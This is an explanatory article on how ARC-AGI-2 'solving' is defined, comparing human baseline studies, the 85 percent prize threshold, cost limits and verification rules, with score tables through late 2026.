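# What counts as solving ARC-AGI-2: human baselines, cost limits and verification rules

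## The benchmark and four answers to what solving it means

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of grid puzzles for testing whether an AI system can work out rules it has not met before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it in March 2025. The Foundation picked puzzles that people could solve without training and that AI systems at the time mostly could not. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine that can learn anything a person can.

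At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0 percent for plain language models and single-digit scores for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8 percent in ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the competition's private test in December 2026. Whether either result means that AI has solved ARC-AGI-2 depends on the definition of "solved", and people use at least four.

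### Tasks, attempts and evaluation sets

Each task is a puzzle with a few example pairs, usually two to five, and one or more test grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid, and the solver must apply the same rule to the test grids. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 squares and use at most ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC-AGI-2* (2026) that the tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only basics such as counting, symmetry and the notion that objects persist. Each task has its own rule, so memorising other tasks should not help.

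The published task e3721c99 shows how this works. Its grids contain coloured rectangles and other shapes, all with holes. The rectangles serve as a key, so if the red rectangle has two holes, every other shape with two holes must become red. Once the solver notices that the number of holes determines the colour, the test grid only requires counting. When the Foundation tried reasoning models on tasks of this kind before the launch, the models checked for symmetry, tried mirror images and recognised which elements connected, but they did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

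Other tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side.

A test pair is a test grid together with its correct output. Of the tasks that the Foundation tested on people, 68 percent had one test pair and the rest had two or more. According to the current rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, a system submits two answers for every test grid and earns the point if either one matches the correct output in every square. The designers allow a second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so even a good solver may need two guesses, and because they may have overlooked other ambiguities or mistakes. The Foundation also counted only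 people's first two attempts when it decided whether a task was solvable.

The benchmark has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but the Foundation has to send its tasks to the servers of companies such as OpenAI and Google to test commercial models. The private set never goes to outside companies and decides the final ranking of the prize competition, in which entries run offline. Chollet and colleagues sorted tasks into the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. In principle, a system should score about the same on all three, provided nobody has fitted it to the public tasks.

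### Why the Foundation replaced ARC-AGI-1

Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. It remained unsolved for about five years, but its worst fault was that a computer could solve much of it without anything most people would call reasoning. The winning entry in the 2020 competition solved 20 percent of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by brute-force program search, in which software tries very large numbers of candidate programs until one reproduces the examples. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the hidden test might reward computing power. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation removed every task that an entry had solved in 2020.

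The Foundation also lacked human data of its own. Two people had tried the hidden tasks and scored 97 and 98 percent. Outside researchers had tested crowd workers, but only on the public tasks, and with their own recruits, time limits and interfaces. For the new version, the Foundation tested more than 400 members of the public on computers and recorded which tasks they solved.

Information about the hidden tasks also leaked through the scores. The same 100 tasks were used in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and the Foundation estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals very little, but entrants who keep the changes that raise their scores gradually fit their programs to those 100 tasks, and the effect accumulates over thousands of scores.

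### The prize standard

The competition rules define success most exactly. A system must score at least 85 percent on the private evaluation set, without internet access and within a fixed computing budget. ARC Prize's general conditions for 2026 also require its makers to publish the code before they learn their official private score.

The case for the budget rests on Chollet's definition of intelligence. In 2019 he argued that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next benchmark in the series, still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a high score at unlimited expense proves little. According to the launch post, brute-force search would eventually solve ARC-AGI-2, but intelligence "is about finding the solution efficiently, not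 exhaustively." Applying this idea to the prize in December 2025, Knoop (ARC Prize, 2025) attributed the remaining gap in accuracy mainly to engineering and held that the gap in efficiency still needed new scientific ideas.

Systems must also run without an internet connection, so that they cannot send the tasks anywhere, and their code must be open, so that other researchers can rerun and study it.

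Data is another resource one might count, besides money. The independent researcher Mithil Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls the ARC benchmark "still unsaturated" for data efficiency, meaning learning from the roughly 1,000 supplied puzzles alone, without a large language model or large amounts of synthetic examples. This standard is stricter than the prize rules but rests on the same idea.

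The prize standard excludes every model available only over the internet, including most of the strongest ones, so an unclaimed prize is poor evidence about what AI can do. Its 85 percent threshold cannot have come from the human results on ARC-AGI-2, because the 2024 competition used the same threshold on ARC-AGI-1 before the Foundation had finished testing people on the new tasks.

### The average-person standard

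When people ask whether AI has reached human level at something, they often mean the level of one ordinary person. The launch post's table of starting scores lists the average human at 60 percent and a panel of "at least 2 humans" at 100 percent.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the fullest case for the lower number. The 98 percent that the leaderboard showed for humans on ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who had attempted all the hidden tasks. The 100 percent shown for ARC-AGI-2 instead means that at least two people solved each task, usually different people for different tasks. The writer knew of nobody who had scored 100 percent on the 120 semi-private tasks, so the post uses the participants' actual performance as the best available baseline and estimates it at 53 percent or lower on that set. By that measure, GPT-5.2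 and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already outperformed humans.

Sceptics about AI have also compared models with typical humans. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared o3's 3 percent with the 60 percent scored by "typical humans off the street" and took the gap as clear evidence that the best models were far below human-level general intelligence. It would be odd to accept this comparison only when AI loses. However, the post had already argued that failing ARC-AGI-2 rules out AGI but passing it does not establish AGI.

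The human average may understate what a typical person can do with time and a reason to persist. It comes from paid volunteers in 90-minute sessions who earned a bonus for each task solved, so skipping a hard task was often sensible.

### The human-panel standard

The argument for a much higher bar comes from the launch post by Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president. The Foundation measures AGI by the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI, and considers AGI achieved when nobody can find tasks in that gap. By this standard, beating the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 is not enough. A system at 70 percent would do so and still fail dozens of tasks that some untrained people had solved, and those failures are what a researcher would most want to study. Solving the benchmark would therefore require a score close to 100 percent. Chollet thought one person could come close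 to that. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written before the launch, he expected a smart human to score over 95 percent with no training.

However, "easy for humans" overstates how easy some of these tasks are. The Foundation kept a candidate task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, out of an average of nine or ten who tried. The panel's 100 percent score follows from this rule. That score also combines the members' successes, so a strictly fair comparison might combine the successes of several AI systems too.

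Nobody has set how close to 100 percent a score must be to count as solving the benchmark, and the last few points may be partly noise. One comment on the LessWrong post suggested that some tasks might have more than one legitimate answer, in which case even an ideal solver would miss a few. Another predicted that no system would ever score above 95 percent. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8 percent, which is about five tasks short of a perfect score on 120 tasks.

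On this reasoning, even a perfect score would not amount to AGI, because the gap covers every task that anyone might devise, and ARC-AGI-2 is one sample. "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI," Chollet wrote in the o3 report, noting that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He later said of ARC-AGI-1, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that a pass shows some ability to handle novelty but "says rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence.

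### The capability standard

The capability standard uses the best score that the Foundation has confirmed on unpublished tasks. It suits someone who wants to know what AI can do today and may not care what the demonstration cost or who owns the code. The Foundation's testing policy serves this purpose, since ARC Prize describes the scores it wants as a "reliable and reproducible signal of AI capability." Large laboratories use the benchmark in much the same way. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC-AGI results on the model cards that accompany their releases.

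The best argument for leaving cost aside is that costs fall. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in a run of 100 tasks that would have cost $456,000 at retail prices, far over the leaderboard's limit. Chollet nevertheless called o3 a genuine breakthrough in his report and advised readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work on price before long. The Foundation still limits cost, capping a verified run at $10,000, or about $83 a task on a set of 120.

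Some system builders use a looser version of the standard, which accepts scores on the public tasks as long as others can reproduce them. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) report 13.33 percent on the public evaluation set for a program without neural networks, and describe this as on a par with the top three private-set scores of 2025. Their code is open, so anyone can check the number without waiting for a small nonprofit to do it. The three sets are matched in difficulty, which gives the comparison some support. But the answers to the public tasks are online, and rerunning a program can't show whether its score came from having seen them.

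### Where the standards part

The Foundation's own statements don't settle which definition is right, because its launch post alone includes an 85 percent threshold for the prize, a 100 percent score for the human panel, a 60 percent human average and a promise to report cost with every future score.

A verified result that the Foundation reported in December 2025 shows why people can disagree about whether a system has solved the benchmark. Software from the AI company Poetiq, running on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 percent at about $30 a task. That score is above the LessWrong estimate for a typical person, below the 60 percent in the launch table and far below the panel's score, so the verdict depends on which human baseline is used. It also depends on whether cost counts, since the system cost about twelve times the 2025 prize limit of roughly $2.50 a task. Verification is the third point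 of disagreement, because this score came from the Foundation's own test on unpublished tasks, while many other reported scores do not. ARC-AGI-1 had problems in the same three areas, with thin human data, vulnerability to brute force and overused hidden tasks.

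## Which human score to compare with

Almost every human figure for ARC-AGI-2 comes from one study, which the ARC Prize Foundation ran with paid volunteers in San Diego. The percentages quoted from it range from about 53% to 100% because they cover different tasks and measure different things.

### How the Foundation tested people

Up to 34 participants at a time sat in a conference room, each working alone at a computer. After a short survey and a tutorial on the interface, they worked through randomly assigned tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. The Foundation held three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025, with 407 people taking part in 515 sessions in total.

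The tasks were candidates for the benchmark, and many were left out of it. Together they had 1,848 test pairs. The researchers recorded 13,405 attempts, of which 8,277, or 62 percent, succeeded. Each person attempted about 33 test pairs on average, so nobody came close to seeing them all.

Any view of a task that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so someone who looked at a grid for ten seconds and moved on was recorded as failing. This definition lowers the success rate, though Chollet and colleagues do not report how many of the failures were such brief looks.

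### How a task got into the benchmark

Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 summary, which covers 1,417 candidate tasks, gives the familiar bar of "two people in two attempts or less." Under the looser rule in the full technical report, a task advanced if at least two people solved one or more of its test pairs.

For a task with one test pair, the two versions are the same. But 45 of the 120 public evaluation tasks have two or three test pairs, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes a system for solving the benchmark. A task with two test pairs could pass the screen if two people solved the easier pair and nobody solved the harder one. Nobody would have solved that task under the definition in ARC Prize's guide to the public tasks, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, which requires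 a person or machine to get every test pair right.

A later check may close this gap. Chollet and colleagues write that two independent outside testers "completed every task" in the three evaluation sets. If completing a task means getting all its grids right, then two people solved each task in full. Each task probably had its own pair of solvers, rather than the same two people working through all 360, because the sentence refers to a chart of how many study participants solved each test pair. If so, the check draws on the same data as the screen and adds little independent evidence.

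The two-person rule also admits some tasks that most people can't do. Suppose nine people try a task and each has a 1 in 9 chance of solving it. The chance that all nine fail is (8/9)⁹, or about 35 percent, and the chance that exactly one succeeds is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 39 percent. The task would therefore pass about 26 percent of the time. If each person instead had a 60 percent chance, it would pass more than 99 percent of the time, so the rule almost never rejects a reasonable task.

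The recorded results make the hard tasks that pass look easier than they are. A task that each person has a 1-in-9 chance of solving passes only if at least two of the nine people solve it, and in those cases the average number of solvers is about 2.3. Its recorded success rate is therefore about 26 percent instead of 11, and a new group of nine would probably do worse.

It is hard to say how many tasks like this are in the benchmark. The LessWrong critic who argued for a low human baseline read from the technical report's chart that more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers. If all of these had been 1-in-9 tasks, a little over 100 others like them would have passed. The true number is probably smaller, since some of the rejects must have been nearly impossible or badly made, and such tasks hardly ever pass. However, the Foundation moved tasks that most people found easy into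 the training set, so the hard ones that passed are concentrated in the evaluation sets.

*ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of analogical reasoning, suggests what the human panel might have scored if the Foundation had kept the tasks that too few people solved. It kept all 200 of its tasks, of which 96 percent were solved by at least two people, and average accuracy was 69 percent. One of the tasks that missed the two-person threshold depended on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of the six people who tried it knew the law, so the task might have passed with a different six.

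### What each percentage counts

| Figure | What it counts | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | The three evaluation sets |
| 75% | Success rate per task or test pair, averaged | The final benchmark |
| 66% | Average person's success rate, or the success rate over all attempts | The final benchmark or the public evaluation set |
| 62% | Successful attempts out of 13,405 | All candidates, including rejects |
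| 60% | Average person, with two attempts | The semi-private set |
| 53% or lower | Average number of solvers, divided by the number of people thought to have tried | The semi-private set |

The 62 percent score is the easiest to interpret, but it is the wrong one for judging AI systems because it includes tasks the Foundation removed for being too hard.

The technical report gives human scores of 66 and 75 percent, but its May 2025 and January 2026 versions define them differently. In the May version, Chollet and colleagues wrote that, on average, 75 percent of the people who tried a final test pair solved it, and that the average test-taker solved 66 percent of the tasks they attempted. In the January version, 75 percent is the success rate when attempts are grouped by task, and 66 percent is the share of all attempted test pairs that people solved. Pooling attempts this way gives more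 weight to people who tried more tasks than averaging over test-takers does. The guide to the public tasks instead describes 66 percent as average human performance on the public evaluation set. These three measures are unlikely to all equal exactly 66 percent, so at least one of the descriptions is probably imprecise.

Whichever wording is right, the gap between 66 and 75 percent could arise from averaging by task rather than pooling all attempts. If ten people try one task and five solve it, while two people try another and both solve it, the success rate is 75 percent averaged by task but 58 percent pooled over the twelve attempts. According to the revised report, two to ten people tried each task, a range wide enough to produce such a gap.

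ARC Prize's launch table gives the 60 percent human score for the semi-private set. The Foundation matched the evaluation sets in difficulty, so that score and the 66 percent on the public set can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Perhaps the 60 percent was an early result, since testing continued until May 2025, two months after the launch. Or the Foundation may have graded tasks with several grids differently in the two cases. Requiring every grid in a task to be right gives a lower score than counting each grid separately.

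The LessWrong critic's 53 percent is the lowest estimate, and it is probably too low. The critic read the chart as showing that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. The Foundation had said that nine or ten people tried each task, and 4.8 out of 9 is 53 percent.

The critic's divisor of nine seems too high. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, or about 7.3 attempts per pair. The Foundation's "about 9-10 participants" may have come from dividing those attempts by the 1,417 tasks, which gives 9.5 but would count a person twice for trying two grids of one task. Dividing by 7.3 seems fairer because the chart shows how many people solved test pairs. With that divisor, the critic's 4.8 solvers give a success rate of about 66 percent, the same as the Foundation's figure for the public evaluation set.

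That match could be partly luck, because 7.3 is an average over all candidates and people may have tried the semi-private tasks more or less often. But the 75 percent figure also fits 7.3 better than 9.5. The critic estimated that the public training tasks in the chart had about 6.4 solvers each. Combining roughly 350 of those with the 360 evaluation tasks gives an average of 5.6 solvers per task, which is 77 percent of 7.3 but only 59 percent of 9.5.

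The typical person's score on the evaluation sets is therefore more likely to be between 60 and 66 percent than near 53. The Poetiq system's 54 percent in December 2025 exceeded the critic's baseline but probably did not exceed the average test-taker's score. The choice of average doesn't matter for the best current models, which score far above all of them.

Outsiders can now check part of this. In its launch post, the Foundation promised to release its human data for the public tasks, and it has since put a dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. With attempt-by-attempt records, outsiders could count how many people tried each grid and so determine which divisor is right. The Foundation did not promise to release the data for the semi-private tasks.

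### Whether the average understates people

People had a strong incentive to skip hard tasks. A new puzzle offered roughly a 62 percent chance of earning $5 for a little over two minutes' work, or about $3 in expectation. Someone who spent five more minutes on a puzzle they had a 1 in 5 chance of solving could expect $1, and gave up the $6 or $7 they could expect from trying new puzzles instead. The pay was very good, which gave people every reason to try the tasks, and they did. But the better the pay for easy tasks, the more money people gave up by persisting with a hard one.

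The timings are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The median time was 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so people did not typically spend long on the tasks they failed. However, Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants went through the tasks in order, as instructed, and sometimes returned to one they had missed, so they don't seem to have been picking out easy tasks for the money. An untimed study with the same tasks would show how much higher the average could go, but the Foundation has not reported one.

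People also make slips, and a grid with a single wrong square is marked wrong even if the person understood the rule. In *ARCANA*, answers with only a typo-level error account for 10.6 points of the 69 percent human average. The effect may be smaller on ARC-AGI-2, because a second attempt lets people correct a slip, but the average would still understate how often people work out the rule.

The ARC series contains tasks with more than one legitimate answer, as one LessWrong comment suspected. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) gives an example in which a red box could turn blue when an extended blue line passes through it or when the line merely touches it, and the given pairs fit both rules.

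Allowing two attempts largely solves the problem in this example, since a solver who notices both rules can submit both answers. The problem remains for tasks with three or more valid answers, and for people who see one rule and stop looking. Recent AI results suggest that few tasks are too ambiguous to solve reliably, because GPT-6.2 could hardly have scored 95.8 percent if finding the official answer were often a matter of luck. The LessWrong critic had already thought it more likely that the hard tasks were well posed but needed a lucky idea. The critic inferred that AI might approach 100 percent while people stayed near 50, and the part about AI has turned out to be right.

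The volunteers were not a random sample either. They lived near enough to San Diego to attend, they chose to sign up, and only 70 percent of those who registered turned up. Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant link between performance and occupation, technical experience, mathematical background or any other trait in the survey, so a surplus of programmers, for example, would probably not have distorted the average much. But people who volunteer for 90 minutes of testing may differ from their neighbours in ways that a short survey misses, and this could bias the average in either direction.

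### Whether one person could score 100 percent

The study could not have produced an individual with a perfect score on an evaluation set. The public evaluation set has 167 test grids, which would take more than six hours at 2.3 minutes each, but a session lasted only 90 minutes. The absence of any known 100 percent score is therefore no evidence that people cannot achieve one.

A perfect score may still be rare. Participants differed considerably in accuracy, and faster ones tended to be more accurate, so a strong solver would certainly beat 66 percent. But a perfect score requires solving every hard task that passed the screen. If a set contained ten tasks that even a strong solver had only an 80 percent chance each of solving, that person would solve all ten about one time in nine.

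ARC-AGI-1 provides the best evidence on how far a strong individual can exceed the average. Its two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks and together solved all of them, according to ARC Prize. *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study of online workers on the public tasks, found an average of 64.2 percent on the evaluation set and 76.2 percent on the easier training set. The two testers therefore scored more than 30 points above the average worker on the evaluation set, though on different tasks. All but 10 of the 800 public tasks were solved by at least one worker.

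These ARC-AGI-1 figures are not equivalent to the ARC-AGI-2 figures beside them in the launch table. If the Foundation had pooled the two ARC-AGI-1 testers, as it pooled participants for ARC-AGI-2, their score would have been 100 percent instead of 98. The 64.2 percent listed for the average person comes from *H-ARC*, whose workers had up to three attempts at each task instead of two. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports accuracy on the training tasks of 59.9 percent on the first attempt, 72.6 percent by the second and 76.2 percent by the third. If the third attempt helped about as much on the evaluation tasks, the two-attempt average there would be close to 60 percent.

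That is about the same as the average for ARC-AGI-2, which seems to support the launch post's claim of "the same relative ease for humans." But the online workers earned much less, $10 for trying five tasks and a possible $1 bonus, so they had less incentive to succeed. Chollet and colleagues also describe the new tasks as harder for people. Test-takers could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost at once, whereas ARC-AGI-2 tasks took an average of 2.7 minutes. A strong individual might therefore score somewhat below 97 percent on ARC-AGI-2, though probably still in the nineties if Chollet's guess of over 95 is close. That individual's score would be the most useful comparison for the best AI systems, but nobody has measured it.

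The Foundation has partly changed its approach for the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules of small interactive games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 people and again describes the benchmark as 100 percent solvable by humans, because at least two people beat each game. In the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. To measure efficiency, however, the Foundation now compares an AI system with the median player on each level instead of the second-best, since a single lucky run could otherwise set the standard. To score 100 percent, a system must still finish every game, which few people would manage, but it only needs to match a typical player's efficiency.

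## The 85 percent prize and limits on cost

The competition's 85 percent threshold is older than ARC-AGI-2, and the Foundation's first reason for it was wrong.

### Where 85 percent came from

In June 2024 Knoop and Chollet announced a $500,000 grand prize for a program that scored at least 85 percent on 100 tasks, according to *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). Good Judgment Open's forecasting question about the contest, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), quotes the organisers' claim that "Humans easily score 85% in ARC."

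In ARC Prize's *Day 1 Update*, the Foundation soon admitted that it had wrongly equated the 85 percent target with average human performance on the public evaluation tasks. Published studies had tested people only on the public training tasks, which are easier. The Foundation fixed its website but kept the target. *H-ARC* later found averages well below 85 percent on both the training and evaluation sets.

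The Foundation does not appear to have published any other derivation, then or when it kept the number for ARC-AGI-2. The threshold is best treated as a convention, since nothing in the human data makes a score of 86 percent a different kind of achievement from 84 percent. It equals 102 of the 120 private tasks, which is more than a typical person would solve and probably fewer than a strong one would. The organisers fixed it before any system came close, so they could not have adjusted it to suit a result.

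### The prize rules and the $50 computer

In 2025, up to five teams could share a $700,000 Grand Prize if they passed 85 percent on the private set, and the money rolled over if nobody did. The terms changed in 2026 because it was the benchmark's last year in the competition. ARC Prize guaranteed $500,000 to the five best entries, including $425,000 for first place, whatever they scored. The 85 percent threshold applied only to a separate $200,000 bonus. A team could therefore have won the main prize with 40 percent if it published its code and satisfied the organisers in an interview.

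Entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. In 2025 each entry had to finish within 12 hours, according to ARC Prize's competition overview. The Foundation supplied a machine with four Nvidia L4 graphics chips and valued the computing time at about $50.

Three different costs per task appear in the Foundation's accounts of that contest. The prize conditions mention about $2.50, dividing the $50 computing allowance by the 120 private tasks gives 42 cents, and the Foundation reported the winner's cost as 20 cents. The last two figures are compatible because a Kaggle run covers both the semi-private and private sets, as Case and Danger mention in describing their own entry, and $50 divided by the combined 240 tasks is 21 cents. The reported 20 cents is therefore probably the whole allowance spread over all the tasks, and a program that finished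 early would have cost less.

The $2.50 limit had little practical effect because spending that much on each of 120 tasks would cost $300, six times what the machine was worth. The Poetiq system's cost per task was about 12 times the stated limit and roughly 150 times what the hardware allowed.

The $50 figure may not apply to 2026. The Foundation said it would announce that year's hardware limits at the launch. A later version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* refers only to "strict competition-specific compute constraints."

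### Results in 2025 and 2026

No team came near the 85 percent threshold in 2025. The best of the 1,455 teams, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent on the private set, and the next two scored 16.53 and 12.64 percent. NVARC's members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, took a language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it further on many artificial puzzles. ARC Prize also credits test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on the example pairs of each new task before the model answers.

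In the final round, by contrast, four teams scored above 85 percent, according to Faisal's account of the 4 December 2026 results. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score and calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal says the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus, but the rules had promised $200,000 to the first team past the threshold, so the Foundation may have changed the terms during the year.

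Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains how Chen's system worked or what it cost to run. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a description too broad to identify Chen's method. But the contest hardware limits the cost. If the 2026 allowance was similar to 2025's, Chen's system cost about 21 cents a task or less to run.

Chen's score is a surprisingly large jump, more than double each of two other 2026 scores. Case and Danger combined their symbolic program with NVARC's winning system from the year before and reached 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent.

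Knoop had judged that efficiency, unlike accuracy, still needed new scientific ideas. Within a year, four teams had met both targets, at least as the prize defined them. Either researchers found those ideas quickly or efficiency was more of an engineering problem than the Foundation had thought. The winners had to publish their code, so other researchers can find out which explanation is right.

### How 120 tasks can give 91.25 percent

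A score of 91.25 percent on 120 tasks equals 109.5 tasks, though under a strict definition no system can solve half a task. The half comes from tasks with more than one test grid. According to the competition page, the final score is the average "across all task test outputs," which could mean either of two calculations.

One scoring method, counting the share of all test grids that a system got right, doesn't fit both Chen's 91.25 percent and NVARC's 24.03 percent. Chen's score would require the private set to have exactly 160 test grids, of which the system solved 146. That size is plausible, since the public set has 167, but 38 correct out of 160 would give NVARC 23.75 percent, and 39 would give it 24.38 percent.

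The other calculation gives each task one point, divided among its grids, so one correct grid out of two earns half a point. This fits the scores much better. Chen's 109.5 points could be 109 complete tasks and half of another. NVARC's score corresponds to 28 and five-sixths points, a total that halves and thirds of a point can produce. The top five scores from 2025 all fit this calculation to two decimal places.

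With partial credit, a system can pass 85 percent while completing slightly fewer than 102 tasks. The effect is small and does not matter for Chen's result, which was 7.5 points above the threshold.

### How the leaderboard counts cost

Commercial models run under different rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, whose notes also cover the two earlier benchmarks, plots each system's score against its cost per task. A commercial model's cost is what a customer would pay at listed prices. When a model has no listed price, the Foundation uses a similar product's price. The notes include provisional estimates based on the prices of o1-pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

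A model often appears as several connected points, one for each level of reasoning effort. For example, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that in July 2026 a Chinese model scored 46 percent on the semi-private set at low effort, 56 percent at high effort and 61.4 percent at maximum effort. However, at maximum effort the model failed several public tasks that it had solved at high effort.

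Listed prices are an imperfect measure of the resources used. They reflect the company's profit or loss, and a price cut makes an unchanged model look more efficient. They are also not quite comparable with the contest's figure, which is based on the price of renting hardware.

The leaderboard's $10,000 cap does not apply to everything the ARC Prize Foundation publishes. Its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run on the newer benchmark that cost $26,000.

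OpenAI's o3 preview shows why a cap seemed necessary. It scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in the larger of two runs and 76 percent in the smaller. The original estimate for the larger run was about $4,560 a task. Chollet and colleagues now estimate $20,000 a task for the larger run and $200 for the smaller. At those rates, the larger run cost about $2 million for 100 tasks, and even the smaller one cost twice the present cap. All these costs are estimates because OpenAI had not put the preview on sale.

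### Scores and costs since late 2025

The table lists the two prize winners alongside selected scores on the semi-private set. The Gemini 3 Deep Think score comes from IntuitionLabs. A dash marks a score quoted without its cost.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Human average and 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC (private set) | 24.03% | $0.20 | Below both |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Below both |
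| December 2025 | Poetiq's software with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $31 | Above only the lowest estimate of the average |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – | Above the average, just short of 85% |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 | Within the likely range of the average |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | Above both |
| December 2026 | Chen's system (private set) | 91.25% | – | Above both |

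AI had therefore passed the human average by early 2026. Deep Think missed 85 percent by less than half a task, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* rounded its score up to "85%". Commercial models had clearly passed 85 percent by the time of GPT-6.2.

Costs have also fallen sharply. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than Poetiq's system had eight months earlier, at less than one seven-hundredth of the cost. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 89 percent for 2 cents a task, while o3's 88 percent had cost an estimated $20,000 a task about 19 months earlier. This millionfold reduction probably overstates the general trend, because o3's larger run was an extravagant demonstration and later models may have learned more about this kind of puzzle from their training data.

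### Whether cost should count

Those who want a cost limit rely on Chollet's view that efficiency is part of intelligence, and that brute force could otherwise solve any task. On a smaller scale, real systems have also raised their scores by spending more. The o3 preview gained 12 points by spending 100 times as much. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent at about 38 times the cost, by making the model revise its answers repeatedly. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, ARC Prize (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words), while Deep Think used 138,000.

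However, the argument from brute force is weaker than it seems, because more computing helps only if the system is already good at picking out likely rules. A 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so no computer could find an answer by trying them all. A practical search has to test candidate rules and keep those that reproduce the examples. Several wrong rules may also reproduce them, and the system has only two attempts at each grid.

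The 2024 competition supports this. The Foundation also kept a public leaderboard for systems that could use large commercial models and 1,000 times the contest's computing budget. ARC Prize (2024) noted with surprise that progress on the leaderboard had closely tracked progress in the contest. Extra spending made little difference until December, when o3 appeared, and it helped greatly then only because OpenAI had a better model.

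The other side holds that an ability exists whatever it costs, and that the cost soon falls. Someone who ignored o3's result in December 2024 because of its price would have been badly prepared for the next two years. Poetiq's system was another early warning. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that, within three weeks of the system's verified 54 percent, the company claimed 75 percent on the public tasks at under $8 per task, using GPT-5.2. The Foundation had not checked that score, but scores were indeed rising and costs falling.

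This seems the better view for anyone asking what AI can do. A cost limit is more useful for comparing methods, but only alongside a minimum score. Case and Danger's symbolic program costs $0.000035 a task, over 5,000 times less than NVARC's. It would beat almost any other method on points per dollar, yet it fails most of the test.

The contest's cost limit also leaves out much of what Chollet means by efficiency. It covers the final run but not the training beforehand, so a team can spend heavily on artificial puzzles and still qualify. A cheap run shows that a system can apply what it has learned at low cost, but not that it learned efficiently.

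### What people cost

The Foundation's launch table listed the human cost as $17 a task. The published pay allows a rough check. Base pay for 515 sessions at $115 to $150 each comes to $59,000 to $77,000. A $5 bonus for each of the 8,277 solved test pairs would add about $41,000. The total is $101,000 to $119,000, or $7.50 to $8.90 for each attempted test pair and $12 to $14 for each solved one. These figures are slightly too high, because the Foundation paid the bonus per task and some tasks had two or more test pairs.

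The launch figure of $17 is close to the $12 to $14 range, and the difference may come from counting tasks instead of test pairs. Each task has about 1.3 test pairs, so a fully solved task would cost somewhat more than $12 to $14. $17 is therefore a reasonable price for one person's solution.

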